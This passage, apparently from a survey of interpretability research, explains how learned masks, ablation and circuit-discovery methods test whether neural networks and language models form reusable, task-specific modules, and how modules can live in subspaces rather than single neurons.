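Every probability starts at 0.9. At each step, the algorithm draws masks at random using these probabilities, runs the masked network on the examples, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

error on the target function + α(l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N).

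The second term pushes all the probabilities down, so a weight tends to stay only if removing it would increase the error. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. It can't rescale them, because that might change the function the network performs.

If α is too small, the mask keeps weights the task doesn't need, and two tasks may seem to share more than they do. If α is too large, the mask removes weights the task needs. To choose α, the researchers train a mask on everything the network can do, raise α until accuracy begins to fall, and then reduce it slightly.

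Csordás and colleagues work with weights because one neuron can serve two functions through different connections. They compare neurons to wires and say the weights do the computing. Suppose the digit network could also multiply. The same ten output units would give the answers for both operations, but one set of weights might connect them to an adder and another set to a multiplier. Masks can separate these two sets of weights, while clustering would have to put each output unit in a single group.

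A mask for addition should leave a network that can add but not multiply. If it does, the surviving weights are enough for addition, but the network may not need them. To test whether it does, researchers invert the mask, removing those weights (the module) and keeping the rest. If only addition needs the module, the network should now fail at addition but still multiply. If the inverted mask for multiplication has the opposite effect, the result is a double dissociation. This works only when the two modules share no weights, since removing a weight that both tasks need harms both.

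Two measures describe how much a pair of masks overlaps. *Intersection over union* divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. *Intersection over minimum* divides the same number by the size of the smaller mask. If addition needs 100 weights and multiplication needs the same 100 plus 280 others, the first measure is 100/380, or about 0.26, and the second is 1.

### Adding and multiplying

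In the first experiment, networks added or multiplied two-digit numbers and gave the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. The researchers tested a feedforward network, in which signals pass through the layers once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

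Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so intersection over union couldn't exceed about 0.26, even if multiplication used all of addition's weights. The two masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between, and the researchers concluded that networks have some tendency to specialise. With only its addition weights, the feedforward network added the numbers even when the input called for multiplication. The LSTM usually gave an answer that was wrong for both operations.

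The inverted masks show how limited this separation was. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights reduced accuracy to 13 percent on addition and 69 percent on multiplication, but removing the multiplication weights reduced it to 20 percent on addition and 17 percent on multiplication. In the LSTM, either removal reduced accuracy on both operations to 6 percent or less. The feedforward network therefore shows a partial dissociation in one direction only, and the LSTM shows none. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) cites this research as evidence that standard networks often fail to develop clean task modules, which is a fair description of these results.

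### Learning addition twice

The next experiment tested for *reuse*, meaning that a network uses the same part wherever it needs the same function. The networks received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. Each sum had its own input and output units, but a single adder in the middle could have handled both.

The researchers gave one LSTM all four numbers together for several steps, so it could do the sums in either order or at the same time. Another LSTM and the feedforward network received one pair at a time, so neither needed two adders. In every case, the masks for the two sums shared few weights. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights for a + b, either from all layers or only from the hidden layers.

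| Network | All layers: a + b | All layers: c + d | Hidden layers: a + b | Hidden layers: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, both pairs together | 2% | 100% | 16% | 97% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% | 96% | 25% | 94% |
| Feedforward, one pair at a time | 20% | 94% | 7% | 62% |

The fall to 2 percent in the first row is unsurprising, because removing the connections from a and b would ruin their sum whatever the hidden layers did. The 100 percent is more informative, because removing a shared adder would have ruined both sums. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned addition twice.

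They also checked that their method can detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers received the same signals for either pair. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers.

When the researchers removed a sum's hidden weights but left the input and output layers complete, the networks still got about 90 percent of both sums right. They suggest that a network contains several subnetworks that can each do the task, but they can't fully explain the result. There is good evidence that these networks don't rely on a single adder, but there may be more than two paths through the network, and a mask may find only one of them.

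Reuse was also rare in a task where it should have been easy. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each new task. Only the first layer needed to change, because it could undo the shuffle and pass the digits to the existing later layers. They retrained that layer each time and froze the later weights that earlier tasks had used, so new tasks could use those weights but not change them. Full reuse would have meant 100 percent sharing in the later layers, but sharing was below 20 percent until the network began to run out of free weights. Starting the masks with a strong preference for old weights increased sharing considerably, so reuse was possible but ordinary training didn't favour it.

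Csordás and colleagues think the difficulty is routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to bring c and d to it in the same form as a and b, then send the answers to different places. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, and training rarely separates the two. The number of times the adder is used may also matter. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) tried to recover a shared sub-function from trained networks and succeeded more often when more outputs used it. With only two sums, a second adder may be easier to learn than the routing.

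If networks often learn a function more than once, explaining one copy isn't enough. Knowing how the LSTM adds a and b wouldn't tell us how it adds c and d, because the two adders could use different methods, one working pair by pair and the other like a clock. A language model could also have separate adders for prices and dates. Switching off one module to remove an ability would then leave the other copies working.

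### Commands, mathematics and photographs

SCAN is a set of artificial commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Networks often fail on combinations that were missing from their training data. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command to test whether networks learn reusable rules even when no combinations are missing. They then trained masks on restricted sets of commands, including one in which "jump" appeared only by itself but other actions appeared in combinations.

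If the networks used a general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept it, because commands like "walk twice" need it too. But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights leading to JUMP. The researchers concluded that the networks had learned to recognise particular combinations instead of learning rules that apply to all of them.

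This conclusion may go too far. The penalty favours the smallest set of weights that can handle the restricted commands, and "jump" alone may need only a direct route from the word to the action. So the mask could remove the link between "jump" and a general rule for "twice", even if the full network uses that link. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick also point out in *Break It Down* (2023) that the SCAN experiments didn't look for a subnetwork that performs a general "repeat" operation.

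The Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems, gave similar results. The researchers trained transformers on five types of problem, including sorting numbers and solving linear equations. Masks trained on the easy questions consistently lowered accuracy on the hard ones, although the same rules apply to both. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets include some easy questions.

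For images, the researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, while keeping the output connections for the missing class. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small convolutional network, and by almost 100 percent for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other nine classes hardly changed. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the small network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which tend to have similar blue backgrounds.

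Hod and colleagues had found that removing their clusters did not usually harm one class in particular. The two results are compatible, because training a mask selects weights that matter to a chosen class and clustering doesn't. But training the mask on nine classes also favors removing any weights that lead to the answer "airplane", since that answer is now always wrong. This may make the classes look more separate than they are in the full network.

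### Whether masks create the modules they find

Learning a mask is a form of training, so it could produce a subnetwork that the original network never used. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that networks with untrained, random weights reached 95.3 percent accuracy on handwritten digits and 65.4 percent on CIFAR-10 after masking. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) improved these results with a better search method. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used different masks on one fixed random network to handle thousands of tasks.

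An accurate result alone is weak evidence that a trained network had learned a module. The same problem arose with the swaps, which matched an algorithm even in untrained language models.

Csordás and colleagues tested this objection by masking about half the layers and leaving the others intact. If the masks had created a new way of doing the task, the intact layers probably couldn't have used the masked layers' outputs. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network doing the two additions, but a smaller version of it lost little accuracy.

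Comparisons with untrained networks also help. In their study of specialisation, Béna and Goodman confirmed that masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) found that a pretrained model's weights for identifying parts of speech were mostly in earlier layers than those for identifying names. When the model's weights had been reset, masks for these tasks were spread evenly across the layers.

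Lepori and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images, three of which followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". A network could learn this rule as a single pattern or check "inside" and "touching" separately. For each part of the rule, they trained a mask to isolate a subnetwork and tested whether it could handle that part but not the other. They then removed the subnetwork and tested whether the rest of the network could handle only the other part. They ran similar experiments on grammar with BERT-Small, a small language model.

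The trained networks generally gave the results one would expect if the parts were separate. But in the same experiments, random networks also had subnetworks that handled one part and not the other. In ResNet-50, the surviving subnetworks from trained and random networks didn't differ significantly for any of the six combinations of rule and part. When the subnetworks were removed, the results for trained and random networks differed significantly in three of the six. In BERT-Small, the results after removal differed in all four cases.

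Removing a module is therefore a better test than keeping only the module. The claim that networks learn addition twice relies on removal. Lepori and colleagues provide good evidence that some networks separate the parts of a task, but half of their ResNet-50 results could be artifacts of the method. They didn't test whether a network uses the same module in different tasks.

Low overlap between masks is weak evidence that two functions are separate, because even masks for the same function in the same network can have low overlap. In one of the ResNets, three masks for "inside" shared at least 96 percent of their weights in every layer, but three masks for the number of shapes shared only 13 to 52 percent.

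Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different solutions to one task. They had GPT-2 choose between "Mary" and "John", and learned masks over the connections between its blocks. After finding one set of connections, they penalised the next search for reusing them. GPT-2 got every example right with either set, but the sets shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections. If the two sets had been found for different tasks, the low overlap would have looked like specialisation.

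Removing either set reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, which is close to guessing. But the search also rewarded sets whose removal left the model unable to do the task, so this result is limited evidence that the model needs both. The removal tests in the addition experiments are more convincing because the search for those masks had no such reward.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar problem without trying to make the circuits different. They used a standard method to search five language models for circuits that copy sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits looked specialised, but those found with common tokens also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. The same tests did detect a difference in a control experiment with small transformers that used different parts for two rules. Researchers who find two different subnetworks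 should therefore test each one on the other's task before concluding that they do different things.

### When networks reuse a part

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick found a clear case of reuse. They trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks that both needed the remainder of a number a after division by 29. One task also needed a remainder of b, and the other a remainder of c. They learned masks over neurons to find those whose combined output separated the possible values of each remainder.

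Removing the neurons for a's remainder reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 4 percent, whichever task the researchers had used to find them. Removing the neurons for b's remainder left accuracy at 3.2 percent on the task that needed it and 28.1 percent on the other. For c's remainder, accuracy was 4.8 percent and 48 percent, respectively. The network evidently used the same neurons for a in both tasks, while the neurons for b and c were only partly separate.

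This doesn't contradict the experiment with two additions. The network received the number a in the same place for both tasks, so it didn't have to route different inputs to a shared part. Csordás and colleagues had already found that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. Language models also show signs of reuse. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) combined circuits for simple text edits to perform more complex ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found that related tasks use overlapping neurons.

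In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether separate parts can work together when the network doesn't have to do the routing itself. They trained a network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with a penalty that encouraged it to use few weights. They then removed each weight in turn to see which operations this affected, and kept the most important weights for each operation. The operations largely shared the early layers, while the later layers were more specialised.

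To compute a(a + b), the researchers gave a and b to the addition subnetwork, rounded its output to binary digits, and passed the result and a to the multiplication subnetwork. With a strong enough penalty, this worked at least as well as the full network, without retraining. The subnetworks were therefore reusable once the researchers supplied the routing, which fits the explanation that routing is hard for ordinary networks to learn. But the researchers had chosen the operations in advance and used numbers of only seven binary digits, so this is far from finding reusable parts in a language model.

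## Comparing coarse and fine circuits in language models

Researchers have to train a separate mask for each function they look for, so comparing many tasks in a language model is slow. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used faster methods that can find a circuit for a single example. They did this for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models, once with blocks as the parts and once with MLP neurons. They could then check whether a model uses the same parts on every example of a task and different parts for different tasks. This is the most direct test so far of whether large or small parts make better units of explanation.

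The tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage, and easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. The models are Qwen3 4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each has between 234 and 1,188 blocks and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

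### Estimating the effect of every part at once

The direct way to measure a part's effect is *activation patching*, an interchange intervention on one part at a time. The researcher replaces the part's activation on the original, clean input with its activation on a corrupted input, such as an addition problem with different numbers, and measures how much this lowers the probability of the clean input's right answer. Each part needs its own run, so a single example could take 350,208 runs when the parts are neurons.

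*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects together. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the score for the right answer changes as each activation changes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, and the score falls by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect of patching the neuron is

(5 − 2) × (−0.4) = −1.2.

The estimate is wrong if the rate isn't constant. If the score is flat near 2 and falls steeply near 5, the gradient at the clean input is zero, so an important neuron seems not to matter. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Li and Subramani used five points. They repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), which changes the rules for computing the gradient, for instance by treating attention weights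 as fixed. In *RelP* (2025), relevance patching came closer to the results of real patching than plain attribution patching did in tests on several models.

### Consistency, necessity and specificity

For each example, Li and Subramani kept the 10 percent of parts with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of its examples. They also tried other cut-offs, but their main results use these.

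They measure *consistency* as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has ten parts and seven are in the task's circuit, the share is 70 percent. They call this share "reuse", but it concerns examples of one task, whereas Csordás and colleagues were looking for one part that serves several functions.

*Necessity* compares the damage from ablating the task's circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of other parts that has the same number of attention heads and MLP layers. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of additions right, 60 percent after losing the random set, and 15 percent after losing the addition circuit. The necessity is (60 − 15)/90 = 0.5.

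The *specificity gap* is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. In the same example, ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 75 points. If ablating each of the other circuits lowers it by 45 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means that ablating the addition circuit harms addition no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

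| | Blocks, EAP-IG | Blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Block circuits are consistent but not specific, and the opposite is true of neuron circuits. Setting activations to zero can give misleading results, but the pattern also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages. The gaps were then 1.6 and 6.9 points for blocks and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

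The RelP result for blocks is harder to interpret than the others. Those circuits have a necessity of 0.11, so removing them does little more damage than removing random sets, and we would expect them not to be specific. The gap of 5.4 points also comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points.

### Why the block circuits look alike

Much of the result for blocks follows from how few MLP layers there are. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, and EAP-IG gives the MLP layers much higher scores. An example's circuit is limited to 24 blocks, and on average 20 to 24 of them are MLP layers, depending on the task. If two circuits each contain 24 of the same 26 layers, they must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. Ablating either circuit removes nearly every MLP layer, which would ruin almost any task. The control for necessity can't be properly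 matched either, because only two MLP layers are left outside the circuit.

The Llama and Qwen circuits include many more attention heads, but they also contain most of the MLP layers, and their specificity gaps under EAP-IG are just as small. Across all five models, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average intersection over union of 0.56.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the blocks that two circuits don't share are specific to their tasks. For this test they used a stricter definition of a task's circuit, keeping only blocks that appear in all 1,000 example circuits. For each pair of circuits, they separately ablated the shared blocks and the blocks exclusive to each circuit. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared blocks did the most damage, and ablating the blocks exclusive to a task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

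Addition was the exception. Ablating the blocks exclusive to its circuit removed 95 percent of the models' accuracy on addition and 25 percent on other tasks. The addition circuit was also specific in most models when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent of blocks. So a few whole blocks can be fairly specific to a task, at least when it is as narrow as two-digit addition.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits of all six tasks share 17 blocks: 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One head sends 76 percent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that have no information to move from other tokens. Another sends 74 percent to the body of the prompt, concentrating on the digits in addition problems, on "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and on the names in indirect object identification. The third divides its attention between the start and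 the body. The study is small, with 16 prompts per task, and it measures where the heads attend, not what they do with the information. But the results fit the idea that these heads do general work that every task needs.

### What low consistency means for neurons

At a consistency of 3.9 percent, examples of a task still have more than 900 neurons in common, because 10 percent of the neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for a grammatical rule. Many of the 24,000 may contribute very little, but the measure counts them all equally.

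In Gemma 2 2B, the neurons that recur across many of a task's examples form a circuit that averages 2,242 neurons, less than 1 percent of the total. On most tasks, ablating this circuit does far more damage than ablating a random set of neurons. The shared neurons are therefore a useful part of an explanation, even though each example also uses thousands of others.

Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification didn't change the models' accuracy. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. When they ablated the 256 features that recurred in at least half the examples, the model still got every answer right. But ablating each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the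 features that pick out the name differ from example to example.

Many researchers hoped that such features would be better units than neurons, but overall they behaved much like neurons:

| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Blocks | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 91–100%, depending on task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap (share of normal accuracy) | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

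Most of the difference in consistency between neurons and features comes from addition, where consistency rose from 4 percent with neurons to 41 percent with features. Autoencoders with four times as many features were no more consistent on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked. Even if features don't make the circuits more stable, they did make them about ten times smaller, with an average of 226 parts. The test covers only one model, and the autoencoders for some layers missed about half of the variation in the model's activations.

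The parts found for different examples can also differ without doing different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying common and rare tokens are interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of their circuits were enough alone to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The other connections varied from one search to the next, even when the kind of token stayed the same. Some of the variation between Li and Subramani's neuron circuits could have the same cause, although they didn't test whether one example's neurons can replace another's.

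### How much depends on the search method

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different parts of a model as important. For the same task and model, their circuits have an average intersection over union of 0.23 for blocks and 0.16 for neurons. By this measure, EAP-IG block circuits for two different tasks are more alike than EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task.

Even one method can find very different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed how EAP-IG combines scores across examples and which activations it patches in. In a task about choosing a later year, the resulting circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG also finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new examples from the same source.

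The contrast between blocks and neurons appears under both methods, so it is much more reliable than the list of parts in any one circuit. But high overlap doesn't show that two circuits work equally well. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, one circuit for indirect object identification recovered none of the model's performance, even though it contained at least 90 percent of the blocks that researchers had identified by hand.

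### Shared parts and shared algorithms

Other researchers have treated shared parts as useful, because an explanation of how a model solves one task may carry over to another task it solves with the same parts. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared indirect object identification with a task called Colored Objects. In Colored Objects, the model reads, for example, that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

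Path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one part on another, showed that GPT2-Medium solves the name and colour tasks in similar ways. In both, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy the answer. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas in the colour task, other heads steer them towards the right object. The two tasks share 25 of the 32 most important attention heads, or 78 percent.

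GPT2-Medium got 49.6 percent of the colours right. Its answer was always one of the three colours in the question, but its inhibition heads weren't giving a useful signal for ruling out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one "negative mover" head to attend to the two wrong colours. If the mover heads responded as they do with names, this should lower their attention to those colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

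This isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the wrong colours. Part of the gain is unsurprising, since the negative mover head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing only that head raised accuracy to 78.1 percent. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 percent, which is better evidence. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, an effect that was expected from the account of the name task and that overlap alone couldn't have shown.

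Li and Subramani object that studies like this one don't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also examined two less similar tasks. Only 17 percent of the parts for choosing a later year also belong to the circuit for names, and 22 percent belong to the one for colours. Of the parts for naming a country's capital, 25 percent belong to the circuit for names and 25 percent to the one for colours.

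But these percentages aren't quite comparable with the 78 percent, which counts only attention heads, while the circuits for years and capitals are about half MLP layers. If we count only heads, the circuit for capitals shares four of its seven heads with the other two tasks, and the circuit for years shares three or four of its nine. The overlap between names and colours is still the highest, but general-purpose heads could account for much of it. The intervention is therefore stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than the 78 percent overlap.

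The heads that do a job may also change as models grow. In GPT2-Large, the name and colour tasks share five of their ten most important heads. In GPT2-XL they share none, although heads important for the name task still act as mover heads in the colour task. A larger model may have several parts that can do the same job, so counting shared parts would miss what its circuits have in common. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) similarly found that activations from one task's circuit could sometimes repair the model's performance on another task, even when the two circuits shared few neurons.

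Mondorf and colleagues also found both kinds of mismatch when they studied ten ways of editing a string of symbols. They used a transformer with 58 million parameters and built circuits from individual activations. Most pairs of circuits had an overlap between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the back overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42, but were worse than most at doing each other's tasks. The circuit for repeating a string could also copy it once with 90 percent accuracy, but the circuit for copying couldn't repeat it.

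The most striking result concerns a task called "echo", which adds a second copy of the last symbol. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could do this, but the two together got 78 percent right. This suggests that the circuits contain parts that can work in new combinations, though it doesn't show that the full model combines them this way. All ten tasks involve editing strings, so the study can't show whether the shared parts would matter as much for an unrelated task.

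### Looking for a level in between

Li and Subramani's results could mean that no level of description has both properties, but they tested only very large and very small parts. One MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. Features are different from neurons, but they are also small, and there are even more of them. They did not test groups of 50 or 500 neurons.

A group of neurons can be consistent even if none of its members is. In the digit network's pair-by-pair adder, each neuron is active in only 1 percent of examples if all pairs of digits are equally common. None appears in half of the examples, so the consistency is 0 percent. The adder as a whole works in every example, so treating its neurons as one group would raise the consistency to 100 percent. The features that pick out names in Gemma 2 2B might form a similar group, with different members active for different names.

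Researchers could also divide the model by its connections. Suppose that one task sends information from block A to C and from B to D, while another sends it from A to D and from B to C. The tasks share all four blocks but no connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen blocks, instead of only the chosen connections, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 points.

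Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits made of connections for ten tasks in five models. The median overlap was 0.11, compared with Li and Subramani's 0.56 for circuits made of blocks. But the connection circuits were also a smaller part of the model, between 0.7 and 3 percent of its connections on average, and smaller circuits overlap less by chance. Two random selections of 2 percent of the connections would have an overlap of about 0.01, and two random selections of 10 percent of the blocks would have an overlap of about 0.05. Both results are therefore roughly ten times what chance would give, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that connections are more specific to each task.

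Running one task's circuit on another task gives better evidence. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for grammar and word use did better on other tasks of that kind than on tasks such as recalling facts, and vice versa. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found a similar division between language and arithmetic. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were alike, but spelling out the same expression without calculating it used a different circuit. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt.

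These results don't contradict Li and Subramani's, because they come from keeping a circuit rather than ablating it. Both tasks could depend on the same general parts while each also needs some parts of its own. In that case, neither circuit could do the other's task, but ablating either one would harm both. Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared connections may be very important even when the overlap is low.

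Attention heads may be a better choice than a mixture of heads and whole MLP layers. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied one type of head and compared two ways of prompting a model to do the same task. On average, 73 percent of these heads were the same for both, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. These heads were therefore somewhat consistent across prompts and somewhat specific to tasks, but the study covered only heads selected for a particular role.

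The shared parts may themselves be the modules worth explaining, as Li and Subramani suggest. A low specificity gap doesn't count against this, because the gap compares tasks, not functions. If all six tasks needed the same adder, ablating it would harm them all and the gap would be zero, even if the adder only did addition. The neuron circuits for easy and hard science questions overlap far more than other pairs do, as expected for such similar tasks, and this lowers their gaps.

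This interpretation is useful only if someone can say what the shared parts do. Merullo and colleagues have done this for the mover heads, which copy the word they attend to, and have tested a prediction that follows from that role. The case is much weaker for MLP layers. The 14 that all six tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B contain 114,688 neurons, half of the MLP neurons in the model. Li and Subramani haven't examined what these layers do, so they could be a few general-purpose modules or thousands of small ones that happen to be in the same layers.

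## Modules spread across many neurons

Clustering puts each neuron in one group, so it can miss a module that shares neurons with other modules. This would happen in the digit network if someone blended the twenty numbers that the readers pass to the adder. A module can occupy a *subspace*, a set of directions in the space of neuron activations, even if every neuron also takes part in other modules.

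### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a network has two neurons and two functions. Function A needs a number a, which the network stores along the direction (1, 1), and function B needs a number b, stored along (1, −1). The activations of the two neurons are then

a(1, 1) + b(1, −1) = (a + b, a − b).

Later parts of the network recover a as half the sum of the activations and b as half the difference. With a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are 4 and 2.

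Both neurons serve both functions. Ablating the first leaves (0, 2), which the network reads as a = 1 and b = −1. Ablating the second leaves (4, 0), which it reads as a = 2 and b = 2. Either way, both numbers are wrong, so someone who ablated single neurons would conclude that the network has no modules.

But the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. Removing the coordinate for b leaves activations of (3, 3), so a is still 3 and b is 0. Removing the coordinate for a leaves (1, −1), so b is still 1 and a is 0. This is a perfect double dissociation in a network with no specialised neurons. There is also no superposition, because two numbers fit into two dimensions without overlapping.

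A rotation can't always separate the two numbers. If the network stores a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), the activations are (a + b, b). These directions are 45 degrees apart, but a rotation keeps the axes at right angles. A more general map can separate the numbers by subtracting the second activation from the first to get a, and using the second activation as b.

### Three levels of modularity

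Saha, Bergen and Khosla, who wrote *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define three levels of modularity that match these cases. They multiply a network's activations, h, by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first two blocks hold the functions to be separated, and the third holds everything else. At the neuron level, Q can only reorder the neurons, which sorts them into three groups. At the next level, it can rotate the space. At the most general level, it can be any reversible linear map that doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. Without that limit, the map could magnify differences in activity that are too small to affect the network's behavior. Each level includes the one before, so the lowest level at which two functions separate shows how they are arranged in the network.

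For networks with known tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two simple readouts. One has to produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other the answers to task B from z_B alone. The researchers then run the network on new examples. At every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero, convert the activations back and let the network continue. They score the result with a *double-dissociation index*:

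DDI = max(0, min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(C_A, C_B)).

Removing A's own block lowers accuracy on task A by Δ_A, and removing B's block lowers it by C_A. The index uses the smaller of the two intended effects and the larger of the two side effects, so a dissociation in only one direction doesn't score well.

They tried this on ten recurrent networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour and must report one or the other, depending on a signal. The intact networks answered correctly about 87 percent of the time for both motion and colour.

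| Block removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Leftover | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended falls average 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects average 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger side effect from the smaller intended fall gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so the index could hardly be higher than 0.37. Only the general map achieved this separation. Sorting neurons and rotating the space both gave an index near zero, whatever the block size.

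### Networks trained on many tasks

The best-known results on modules in recurrent networks come from networks that learn many tasks at once. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained each network on 20 related tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, and found clusters of neurons that specialised in certain groups of tasks. Ablating a cluster harmed performance on tasks that shared a particular computation, but not on others.

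In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for the reason in similar networks trained on 15 tasks. They found that the networks reuse *dynamical motifs*, patterns of activity that each carry out one computation. For example, several tasks require a network to remember a direction, and the network uses the same ring of stable states for all of them, with one state for each direction. Ablating a cluster harms the tasks that need its motif. Driscoll and colleagues describe motifs as a unit of computation between the neuron and the network.

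They also tested whether networks could reuse motifs in a new task. They trained networks on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed for a third, then taught the third by adjusting only the input that identifies the task. These networks learned it about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that lacked one of the motifs learned much more slowly or failed. Reuse was clearer here than in Csordás and colleagues' addition experiments, perhaps because these tasks share their inputs and outputs, which avoids the routing problem.

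Yang and colleagues found the clusters when neurons used the softplus activation function, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never negative, but generally not when they used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Driscoll and colleagues argue that a network keeps computations apart by putting them in perpendicular subspaces, and that this favours separate neurons when activations can't be negative. In the two-neuron example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular because 1 × 1 and 1 × (−1) add up to zero. Without negative numbers nothing can cancel, so two patterns are perpendicular only if they have no active neurons in common.

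Driscoll and colleagues compared activity in both kinds of network. The relations between tasks looked similar, so they concluded that tanh networks have the clusters too, but "not aligned to unit axes". Saha and colleagues tested this by ablation, in networks with 256 neurons and 11 tasks. They compared the Anti task, in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, with DM1, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

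For each neuron, they measured how much its activity varied during each task. They counted a neuron as specialised if the variance was at least three times as large in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74 percent of the neurons in the softplus network were specialised, but only 30 percent in the tanh network. The index shows a much smaller difference once the search goes beyond neurons:

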